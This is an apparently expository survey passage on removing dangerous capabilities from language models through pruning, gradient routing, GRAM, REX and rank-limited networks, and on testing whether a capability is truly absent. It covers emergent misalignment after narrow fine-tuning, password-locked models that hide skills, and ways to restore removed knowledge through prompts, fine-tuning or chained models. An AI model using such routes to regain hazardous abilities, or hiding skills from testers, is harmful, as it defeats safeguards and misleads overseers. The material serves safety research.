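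Following instructions seems more fragile, at least when a model has learned it through later training. In Salim's pruned Llama 3.1, this ability declined faster than knowledge. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025) seems to find the opposite. Deleting 40% of the feed-forward neurons from a one-billion-weight Llama reduced its knowledge but raised its instruction-following score from 0.104 to 0.152. However, this was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and 0.152 is still a very poor score. In the instruction-tuned version, pruning removed the gains from tuning.

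None of these teams was trying to remove reasoning, and Nguyen's team calibrated mostly on chains of reasoning, which should help preserve it. A mask chosen for translation alone might damage reasoning more, and Yamaguchi's biomedical models did lose more of their general ability when the calibration data left out general text.

### Putting the facts back

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removing knowledge cannot by itself stop a model from using it. In their example, a developer wants a model that knows about zebras but not tigers, and removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still needs "striped" for zebras, and it still knows what a cat is. A user can therefore describe a big, striped cat in the prompt and ask about that. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after removal and x a question about tigers, then

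M̂(description + x) ≈ M(x).

The same trick works on a model that never learned about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, but O'Brien's results with filtered models support their argument. Pruning makes the problem worse because it tends to damage a model's memory long before it damages the ability to use supplied information. Jin's team recommend giving pruned models documents to make up for lost facts, which is useful to a company that wants a cheap model but is also a way to get around a restriction.

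Removal still has some value because the user has to find the missing information and know that it is relevant, and a prompt may not convey a skill that takes long practice. But the hospital would also need to filter its translator's inputs and outputs. Shumailov and colleagues recommend such filtering but expect it to be imperfect, since whether a request is harmful often depends on its context.

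People can also combine restricted models. Jones and colleagues argued in 2024 that people can misuse models together even when each is safe on its own. A user could divide a harmful project into innocent-looking parts, give each part to a model that is good at it, and assemble the results. Drexler's narrow services would together have general capability by design, so testing each service separately would miss this risk.

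### When the wanted skill is the dangerous one

Extraction helps least when the wanted and unwanted skills are nearly the same. A good programming assistant can read unfamiliar code, work out what happens on unexpected inputs and write a short program to check. Someone attacking software needs the same skills, and could exploit a flaw that the assistant finds for the owner to repair.

The calibration data for Jha's coding specialists included 358 records of an AI agent repairing software and 358 dialogues in which a model used tools. Such data suits a coding assistant, but it also helps preserve the model's ability to do the multi-step work that an attacker would want to automate.

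A developer might still remove some specialist knowledge, such as the details of particular attacks, but a user could paste many of those details into the prompt. Separating attack from defence is also probably harder than separating Python from other programming languages, which Pochinkov and Schoots could barely do in smaller models. For a coding model, restricting who can use it and which systems it can reach would probably achieve more than a better mask.

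### Many circuits or one algorithm?

Michaud and colleagues end their paper by asking where a model's generality comes from. The model may have learned a large, varied collection of circuits, each suited to particular tasks. If so, a developer should in principle be able to build a strong specialist by moving the right circuits into a smaller network. But if the model's intelligence comes from a single algorithm that it applies to everything, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be difficult or impossible to build. A strong specialist would need the general algorithm too, so it would be narrow mainly in what it knew.

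Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found signs of both in OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights. They tried to separate the directions in its weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. To do this, they measured curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Directions that many inputs share still have high curvature when it is averaged over millions of tokens, while the effect of a direction that stores one memorised passage almost disappears, even though it may matter a lot for that passage.

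The researchers then applied a mask to these directions instead of to single weights:

W′ = Σ mᵢⱼ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ

W is a weight matrix, the vectors vⱼ are the main directions of its input, and the vectors uᵢ are the main directions of the gradients at its output. The mask entry mᵢⱼ is 1 if the pair uᵢ, vⱼ has high average curvature and 0 otherwise. The edit changed only three of the later layers.

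| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied source | 93–99% |
| Answering from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one maths problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It mostly retained common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

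To some extent the method guarantees this pattern, since it keeps whatever most inputs use. The more informative result is which tasks depended on what it removed. In this model, arithmetic behaved more like a store of facts than a general ability. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised the sums or used narrow machinery to calculate them.

Language models most plausibly have a shared core for language and reasoning, and many narrower structures. That would explain why facts disappear before reasoning, and perhaps why maths suffered when Kum's team deleted weights for code. Extraction could remove many of the narrow structures, but any specialist model that needed the core would keep it. Nobody knows how much such a core can do on its own. If most dangerous abilities depend on specialist facts, losing those facts could still reduce the risk a lot.

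### Narrow training with broad effects

The same character traits may also affect how a model behaves across different tasks. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects also caused it. GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

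Wang and colleagues split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, affected the behaviour most. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models and linked them to web pages with recurring stories about villains and domination. The bad advice seems to have strengthened a character the models had already learned from such text.

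Training can produce a narrower change, but not by default. Anna and Ed, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, added a penalty for changing a model's behaviour in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The related paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the generally misaligned solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one, which may be why ordinary training produces it.

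Later studies have questioned how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted becoming misaligned when trained on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched their lengths, training on risky advice could misalign the model again. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer prompts substantially change the results of the standard test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. These findings are good reasons to distrust exact rates and claims of a quick cure, but weaker reasons to doubt that the effect exists, since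 Rao's team also reproduced it.

Emergent misalignment provides little evidence about whether skills share one algorithm. Training GPT-4o on advice about cars changed how it used abilities it already had, such as explaining how to rob a bank. A mask for programming might well keep whatever features control how the model uses its abilities.

Recovery training also carries a practical risk because it is a form of narrow fine-tuning. Public code contains security flaws, and a developer who used it to repair a coding model could make the model broadly misaligned without noticing any sign of this in its programming scores. Wang and colleagues found that data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. However, heavily pruned models are often incoherent, and the team did not test any pruned models.

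### Reliability, honesty and refusals

An extracted model may become less reliable even at the task it was extracted for. If pruning damages recall first, the model will lose some facts about the subject it was meant to keep. This may be one reason Yamaguchi's biomedical models invented more content as they lost experts. Merullo's example of correct reasoning followed by a wrong sum would be just as worrying in a hospital, where a dose may need converting for a leaflet.

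Pruning can also make a model appear more honest. As Martra's models lost knowledge, they scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods (the correlation between the two scores was −0.86). Martra attributes the rise to the way the test is scored rather than to a gain in truthfulness. A model that has lost its knowledge of a popular myth may be less likely to choose it.

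*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant attention heads made GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models reproduce much less of their training text word for word. The models largely kept their performance on the task used to guide the pruning, whereas random pruning often reduced copying only by severely damaging the model. Less copying could be a useful side effect for privacy and copyright, although the models tested are old and small.

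Refusals are a bigger concern for safety. A pruning score based on translation doesn't measure how much a weight contributes to refusing requests for help with a weapon, because ordinary translation data contains no such requests. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and that a single direction in the model's internal state controls refusal. A safeguard that compact might survive heavy pruning or disappear after light pruning. The instruction-tuned Llama's loss of its tuning gains is a bad sign, since models usually learn to refuse during the same late stage of training, but Martra did not test refusals.

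Losing refusals would matter mainly if dangerous abilities remained, and pruning often leaves abilities that a little training can restore. Recovery training could also weaken the refusals further unless its data included examples of them. The hospital could end up with a translator that has less knowledge of virology than the original model but is less likely to refuse requests that draw on what remains.

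## Does separation work better when it is built in during training?

Pruning requires finding what to cut in a network that wasn't trained to keep skills separate. Developers could instead choose where a skill will form before training the model. If a model learns virology only in a few neurons set aside for it, deleting those neurons should remove virology and little else. Weight-sparse training makes circuits smaller, but it doesn't let developers choose where each skill forms. Several newer methods do, by controlling which training examples can change which weights.

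### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed limiting this with masks that depend on the example. If a is a layer's output and m is the mask for the current example, the layer passes on

a′ = m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a),

where stop(a) equals a but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask doesn't affect the model's prediction. It affects only the learning. Where m is 0, the error signal can't travel back through that neuron, so the example can't adjust the weights that feed into it.

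Cloud's team first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained the first 16 numbers only on the digits 0 to 4 and the other 16 only on 5 to 9, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a second decoder to reconstruct every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well, but produced nearly the same picture every time for 0 to 4. Leaving out data would not have achieved this, because when the researchers trained a network on only one group of digits, its 32 numbers still held enough information to reconstruct the other group accurately. A model can therefore pick up some of a missing skill from related data, even though data filtering is the usual reference for a model that truly lacks a skill.

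The researchers next tried to remove the subject of forests from a language model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They counted any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland as a forest story, which covered about a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to the model and let chosen words in the forest stories train mainly those neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and repaired the damage with a very short training run on other stories.

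When every forest story was labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data was the most durable way to remove the models' ability to predict them. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of that ability than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also made the models worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

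Routing can beat filtering even though both depend on the same labels. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. The extra neurons learn some useful features from the labelled forest stories. Those neurons also respond to unlabelled forest stories and help to predict them, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's internal state, but that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

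They also tried the method on virology, in a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and by 1.69 on papers about potentially dangerous biology. After 32 steps of general repair and some retraining on two biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on the biology papers and 0.03 higher on general text. A rise of 0.18 means the model typically gave the right token about a sixth less probability. The gap barely changed when the researchers left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words. But the lasting damage was modest, and an attacker would have more than two papers to retrain the model on.

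### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that blocking the error signal at a neuron's output changes the gradients for other parts of the network and still lets sensitive examples adjust the weights that lead out of the protected neurons. Their method, selective gradient masking, calculates every gradient as usual and then sets those of the protected weights to zero.

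In this method, text labelled as sensitive updates only a small set of weights reserved for it. The model processes text labelled as safe with those weights switched off, so it learns to work without them. Text without a reliable label updates all the weights as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

In the first test, a model with 64 million weights learned from stories in English and Spanish, and the researchers tried to remove the Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. To see how much Spanish ended up in the wrong place, they left the labels off a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

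965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from unlabelled Spanish as it would from any other text. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The likely reason is that Spanish text without a mask still mostly changed the reserved weights, as absorption would predict. The researchers found this by measuring the gradients directly.

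The second test used more realistic labels, which came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model predicted biology worse than either filtered model and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. It needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

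They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology, until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| How the team removed biology | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

This is a large advantage over unlearning, but the small lead over the weak filter probably means little, because the masked model was slightly worse at general text, which by itself slows relearning. Shilov's team also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance. In that comparison, the later part of the masked model's relearning looked like the weak filter's.

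Biology from Wikipedia is also a mild stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and these models were too small for tests such as WMDP-Bio to be informative. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share a weakness that *Deep Ignorance* found in filtered models, which could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

### GRAM: one core and several modules

A company may want to give vetted virologists a model that knows virology and give everyone else one that doesn't. If it does this by filtering the training data, it needs a separate training run for each combination of permitted subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that produces all the combinations from one run.

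Each layer keeps its usual block of neurons, the core, and gains one small extra block, or module, for each sensitive subject. The output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where Eᵢ is the module for subject i and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The developer's labels decide which modules run, so GRAM has no learned router like the one in a mixture-of-experts model. In the main experiments, training followed these rules, in which the core also includes the attention heads and everything else the subjects share:

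| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| General, four batches in five | Core | Core |
| General, one batch in five | Core and a random module | Core and that module |
| Virology, half of the batches | Core and virology module | Virology module |
| Virology, the other half | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |

The second rule gets the core used to having a module running, so that switching one on doesn't disturb general ability. The last rule deliberately lets the core learn from some of the virology text, and Roland and colleagues treat the amount as adjustable. In a small experiment with stories, always letting sensitive text change the core, rather than never, raised general performance from 0.90 to 0.97 on their scale. It also raised performance on the subjects they wanted to remove, from 0.69 to 0.89.

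To remove virology, the operator sets that module's m to 0. This is enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, although customers who see only its answers can't tell whether the module is switched off or deleted. A developer who releases the weights has to delete the module from the file, because otherwise anyone could switch it back on.

### What the compute ratio measures

The scale in that experiment is the compute ratio. Equal differences in loss can mean very different things for different subjects and sizes of model, so Roland's team converts each loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data, measure its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way, and fit a curve,

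L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

to the loss after s steps. They then turn the curve round to find how many steps the baseline would need to reach any given loss:

compute ratio = (steps for the baseline to reach this model's loss) / (steps for the baseline to reach its own final loss)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. If GRAM with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 on subjects the model is meant to keep and as low as possible on removed subjects.

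Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so the last 40% of training may lower it very little. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model kept 60% of its virology knowledge. If α were 0.1, that ratio would correspond to a loss only about 5% higher than the baseline's. A model with that 5% gap could still lack most of the specialist facts, because general text already teaches a model the grammar and common words of a virology paper.

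The results on children's stories show that the ratio can stay high even when a model has never seen a subject. Roland's team trained models with 26 million weights and made four of 48 story topics removable. For the last column, they fine-tuned each model on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Wanted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
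|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Separate modules without a core | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The adapters are small add-on matrices, one set per topic, which the team trained on top of a finished model that had been trained only on general stories. MaxEnt trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text. A filtered model, trained without the removed topics, still had a ratio of 0.78 on them, because it had learned most of what it needed from other stories.

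The difference is easier to see in what the models write. In one prompt, a whirring noise outside wakes a boy before dawn. With the module for stories about aliens switched on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, the story was still sensible, but the boy saw tiny robots working in the fields instead of an alien.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

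The main test used real text and models with 800 million weights. The general data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each had 40 million tokens, so together they made up about 1% of the data. The general data included papers from other sciences in the same format, so that a model couldn't do well on virology papers just by learning that format.

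GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, wanted subjects and removed subjects, and it used a fifth of the training computation. With its module on, GRAM's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Unlearning looked successful at first, but fine-tuning on the removed subjects reversed most of its effect. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

Adapters did about as well as GRAM, so it is hard to credit gradient routing itself for GRAM's results. Both methods put most of what a model learns about a sensitive subject into parts that a developer can remove. They have little else in common, so that shared feature may be enough when all the labels are right. GRAM had one clear advantage, which was that its modules worked well together. Its performance on virology stayed the same when the other three modules were also on, but adapters got worse when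 the team combined them. One GRAM model with four modules can therefore serve 16 combinations of subjects.

GRAM's greater advantage appears when labels are missing. In a separate experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million weights after removing the labels from half of the data. GRAM let unlabelled text train the core and every module, while the other methods treated it as general text. With all sensitive subjects switched off, these were the compute ratios:

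| Method | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | not given | 0.85 |

Lower is better in the last column, so GRAM removed much more than either alternative for a small loss of general ability. This required shrinking the modules to about an eighth of their usual relative size.

This is the best argument for routing over filtering, since no developer has perfect labels for trillions of tokens. But the experiment hid half the labels regardless of what the text was about. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of material, such as a laboratory method described in a forum post, and absorption may work less well for text that doesn't resemble the labelled examples. Shilov's Wikipedia test is somewhat reassuring because its labels came from a real classifier and applied to whole articles, so they missed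 any biology in articles on other subjects.

### Does it hold for larger models?

Roland's team repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more training data for the larger models. Filtering removed subjects more effectively as the models grew, and GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's. The team argues that a small model learns mostly general language from any text, so it can learn the same things from other text. A larger model also learns specialist material that general text can't replace.

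This is encouraging, but part of the trend in resistance to fine-tuning probably comes from how the test was designed. The simulated attacker always had 512 passages per subject, about half a million tokens, while the general training data grew a hundredfold between the smallest and largest models, so the attack was much smaller relative to the larger models' training data. There was also only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

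At 5 billion weights, GRAM did better on virology with its module on than the trend predicted. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a software change. In the smaller GRAM models, gradients from general text had leaked into the modules and diluted what they learned, so the team compensated by showing those models the sensitive subjects three or four times as often. They fixed the leak for the largest model but kept the extra repetition. The anomaly affects how well GRAM keeps a subject and gives no reason to doubt that it can remove one.

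The more serious limits apply at every size. Roland and colleagues measured only loss, not whether a model with its virology module off could help someone with a practical task. They also did not test the effect of instruction tuning, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Half a million tokens is little data for an attack. O'Brien's team used up to 305 million against their filtered models, nearly 600 times as many, and Roland and colleagues expect heavier attacks to recover some of the capability even from filtered models. They also accept that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

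### Moving knowledge that is already there

Gradient routing, selective masking and GRAM all shape a model as it learns, so a developer can't apply them to an existing model. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues published REX, a three-stage method that avoids this limitation for mixture-of-experts models. They used it before deleting the experts that held hazardous knowledge.

First, they look for experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. If fᵢ is the share of tokens for which the router selects expert i, they calculate

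Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general).

In every layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest differences and scale down the originals to weaken what they know.

Second, they continue training on both kinds of text. Of the experts, hazardous text updates only the eight new ones, and general text updates only the old ones. General text can't use the new experts, so the old ones are trained to process it without them. The old experts also gradually lose hazardous knowledge because hazardous text no longer updates them. Additional penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.

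Third, they delete the new experts and use RMU, the unlearning method, to suppress what is left. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU, a general exam.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, original | With new experts | After deleting them | MMLU, original | MMLU after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
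| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 68.7 |

For the middle column, Jin and colleagues put the new experts back after the RMU stage, which raised Qwen's score by 48 points. They are only partly right to conclude that the hazardous knowledge is stored in those experts, since deletion alone had accounted for less than half of Qwen's fall. RMU suppressed much of the knowledge left in the other experts, and the new experts gave the model a way to answer without that knowledge.

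The new experts are still somewhat specialized. In Intern-S2, before RMU, deleting them lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 79%. But masking gradients without the other two mechanisms left 68.4%. The masks stop new hazardous knowledge from entering the original experts but can't remove what is already there, which is a good reason to separate skills while a model first learns them.

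REX also hurt performance on subjects close to its target. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the fall in MMLU scores. On those subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after the full procedure, compared with 85.8% with RMU alone, a loss large enough to matter in a hospital. Separating cybersecurity knowledge did less damage to other abilities. Qwen's score on the equivalent hacking test fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, while its MMLU score fell by less than two points.

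Jin's team, unlike Roland's, tested what happens after instruction tuning. They put the new experts back, fine-tuned the whole model on ordinary instructions, and then deleted the experts again. Intern-S2 ended at 55.0% and Gemma at 41.3%. Both, like Qwen, scored well below versions of the same models that had undergone ordinary unlearning and the same fine-tuning, so much of the separation survived. However, this helps only a developer who fine-tunes before release. Someone who fine-tunes the public model doesn't have the new experts to absorb what the training brings back, and Qwen's score rebounded when the team fine-tuned it after the deletion.

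### Models with adjustable capacity

In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) apply least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each user only the access the task requires. They build networks in which the operator can shrink the usable part of each weight matrix for a particular request, rather than networks made of separate modules.

They replace a matrix W with a product of two matrices, B and A, and use only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

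W(g) = B_g A_g = Σᵢ₌₁ᵍ bᵢaᵢ

Here bᵢ is a column of B and aᵢ is a row of A. Each product bᵢaᵢ adds one simple pattern to the matrix, and the rank g is the number of patterns the model can use. The patterns are nested, so a model at rank 100 can use all the patterns available at rank 50, plus 50 more. Lowering the rank of an ordinary model ruins it. Rauba and colleagues therefore train at both full rank and a randomly chosen lower rank in every step, so that the first few patterns work without the others.

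Lower ranks mainly reduced accuracy on difficult problems. On one puzzle, deciding whether a string of letters contains a shorter string, a Qwen model with half a billion weights got 99.7% right at its full rank of 896 and about 78% at rank 56. When the researchers started every problem at the lowest rank and raised it only if the model's output was uncertain, accuracy was about 90% and the average rank was 178.

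This saves capacity, but it sorts requests by difficulty rather than danger. A harmful question may be easy enough to answer at low rank. A system that adds capacity whenever the model's confidence is low would also add it for a hard question about pathogens, unless a separate mechanism detected the danger.

Rauba's team searched for combinations of layers and ranks that lowered a model's exam scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while leaving its scores in other subjects almost unchanged. They found many. As with other searches for parts to disable, the team may have found ways to break the model's answers without finding where the knowledge is. They warn that no particular rank corresponds to a particular skill, and that fine-tuning or clever prompts may recover what the method suppresses.

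There is some evidence that a low rank does more than make a model refuse. When a model was told not to answer a puzzle about brackets, a simple classifier could still recover the right answer from the model's activations at high rank, but not at the lowest ranks, where the model had apparently stopped working out the answer. But the full matrices are still in the model file, so the restriction works only while the operator controls the model.

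### Removing a danger or keeping a skill

Separation seems to work better when it is built in during training than when it is added later, at least for removing a subject that the developer can name. Shilov's and Roland's models resisted relearning about as well as filtered models, and much better than unlearned models. Neither team compared its method with pruning an ordinary model for one task, so the advantage over extraction is an inference. It is a reasonable one because extraction also starts from a model whose abilities share weights, and this sharing is what makes unlearning so easy to reverse.

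But these methods are blacklists, in Casper's terms, and extraction is meant to be a whitelist. Gradient routing and selective masking remove a subject that the developer labelled before training and keep everything else. REX does the same to an existing model, but less completely. GRAM offers more choice, but its core always runs, so a model with every module switched off is still a general model. If the hospital used GRAM for its translator, it could leave out virology, but the translator could still write code, give legal advice and do anything else that nobody had put in a module.

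Nested networks follow the whitelist idea in aiming to grant only the abilities a request needs. Rauba and colleagues have shown that they can reduce a model's general ability and suppress named subjects, but have not shown a setting that keeps chemistry and disables everything else.

Roland's comparison with separate modules suggests why keeping one skill is much harder. Without a shared core, a module had to learn basic English from the stories on its own topic, and its compute ratio on that topic was only 0.18. Those modules had very little data, and a larger module might do better. Still, most skills probably need a large shared core, which is also useful for many other things.

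*EMO* is probably the closest thing to a whitelist built in during training. This mixture-of-experts model learned to group its experts by subject, and it lost very little performance when its developers kept only a quarter of them. But that result only measures how well the model retained the abilities it was meant to keep, and the remaining experts may still be able to do a lot in other subjects.

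A developer could also reverse GRAM by making translation the core and putting all other text into removable modules. If only translation data could change the core, it would be much like a small model trained on narrow data, without the broad knowledge that good translation may require. If the core also learned from other text, it would start to become general again. Researchers could use GRAM's dial to look for a useful setting between the two, but so far they have used it only to keep named subjects out.

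## How could anyone verify that a capability is absent?

One good answer about growing a pathogen proves that a model has some virology ability, but no single observation can prove that it has none, whether the developer pruned the model, routed its training or filtered its data. Developers can only gather evidence that an ability rarely appears, is limited or would be hard to restore.

### Failed test questions

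The simplest evidence is a long run of failures. If a model succeeds on a randomly chosen question with probability p, it fails n independent questions in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all 3,000 test questions, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million questions, again with no successes.

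The questions also have to be independent. If the 3,000 are 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the model always succeeds or fails on all ten wordings together, the upper bound on its success rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. A grader who misses half of the successes doubles the bound. Even a 0.1% success rate may be too high, because someone who can try 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

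Multiple-choice tests need a different calculation, since random picks still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. A model that scored exactly 25% on WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions could, within the 95% limit, reliably answer nearly 3% of them (about 35) and pick at random on the rest.

The bound's main weakness is that it covers only questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. An attacker looks for a prompt that works rather than drawing prompts at random. Testing three thousand direct questions in English provides no bound for questions in Korean, or for a request hidden in a leaflet that the model has to translate. Barez and colleagues therefore call for adversarial testing, in which testers try to get the knowledge out. They also warn that concentrating on a few measures leads people to neglect other ways a model can fail.

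### How hard should testers try?

Fine-tuning is a stronger test than prompting because it can bring back a skill that no prompt would reveal. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models they had trained to hide skills. The models used a skill only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover a hidden skill fully. It could also recover other hidden skills, even ones locked with different passwords.

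Greenblatt's team warn that the method may be unreliable when testers have no high-quality demonstrations, which could well be the case for a dangerous skill that few people have. A pruned model is also harder to test than a password-locked one, which still has the whole skill. The pruned model may have to relearn part of it, so a handful of demonstrations might not restore a skill that a few thousand would.

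*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tries to measure how much a model had to learn by limiting the number of weights that fine-tuning may change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. In a model with a billion weights, ten thousand is one in 100,000. Such a small change can hardly contain a complicated new skill, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

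Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits instead of weights. A tester shows the model one training example at a time. Before the model trains on an example, the tester records its loss on the right answer, which is the number of bits needed to encode that answer using the model's predictions. The excess description length is

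EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The first term sums the losses on all n examples, each measured with the weights θᵢ₋₁ from just before the model trained on that example. The second is the total loss the finished model, θ*, would have on n new examples of the same kind. The difference is the amount of generally useful information the model absorbed from the training data.

Suppose two models need 8 bits per answer before training and 1 bit after training on 1,000 examples. The first improves abruptly after ten examples, so its total is 10 × 8 + 990 × 1 = 1,070 bits. Subtracting the 1,000 bits that the trained model would need for the same examples leaves an EDL of 70 bits. The second improves steadily, averaging 4.5 bits per answer, so its EDL is 4,500 − 1,000 = 3,500 bits. The two models have identical scores before and after training, but the first probably had the skill already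 and the second probably had to learn it.

*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. This held across several model families and tasks, including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Sometimes a single example was enough to bring out an existing skill.

Testers can misread an extracted model's EDL in several ways. The model improves quickly at the start of training as it learns the expected answer format, which a tester could mistake for a returning skill. A low EDL is informative only if the model also improved, because a model that only memorises random labels also has an EDL near zero. Rare inputs contribute little to the total, so if one question in 1,000 concerns the step that makes a pathogen dangerous, relearning that step will barely change the average.

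None of this determines how much effort is enough. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* approaches that question by comparing the labour and skills of testers with those of the human attackers they stand in for. The hospital would have to ask who might steal its translator, how much virology text they could collect and how good they are at fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens per subject in their test, which they describe as a model of a limited adversary. They gave every model the same sample and counted each one's best result during fine-tuning, which at least made the comparison fair.

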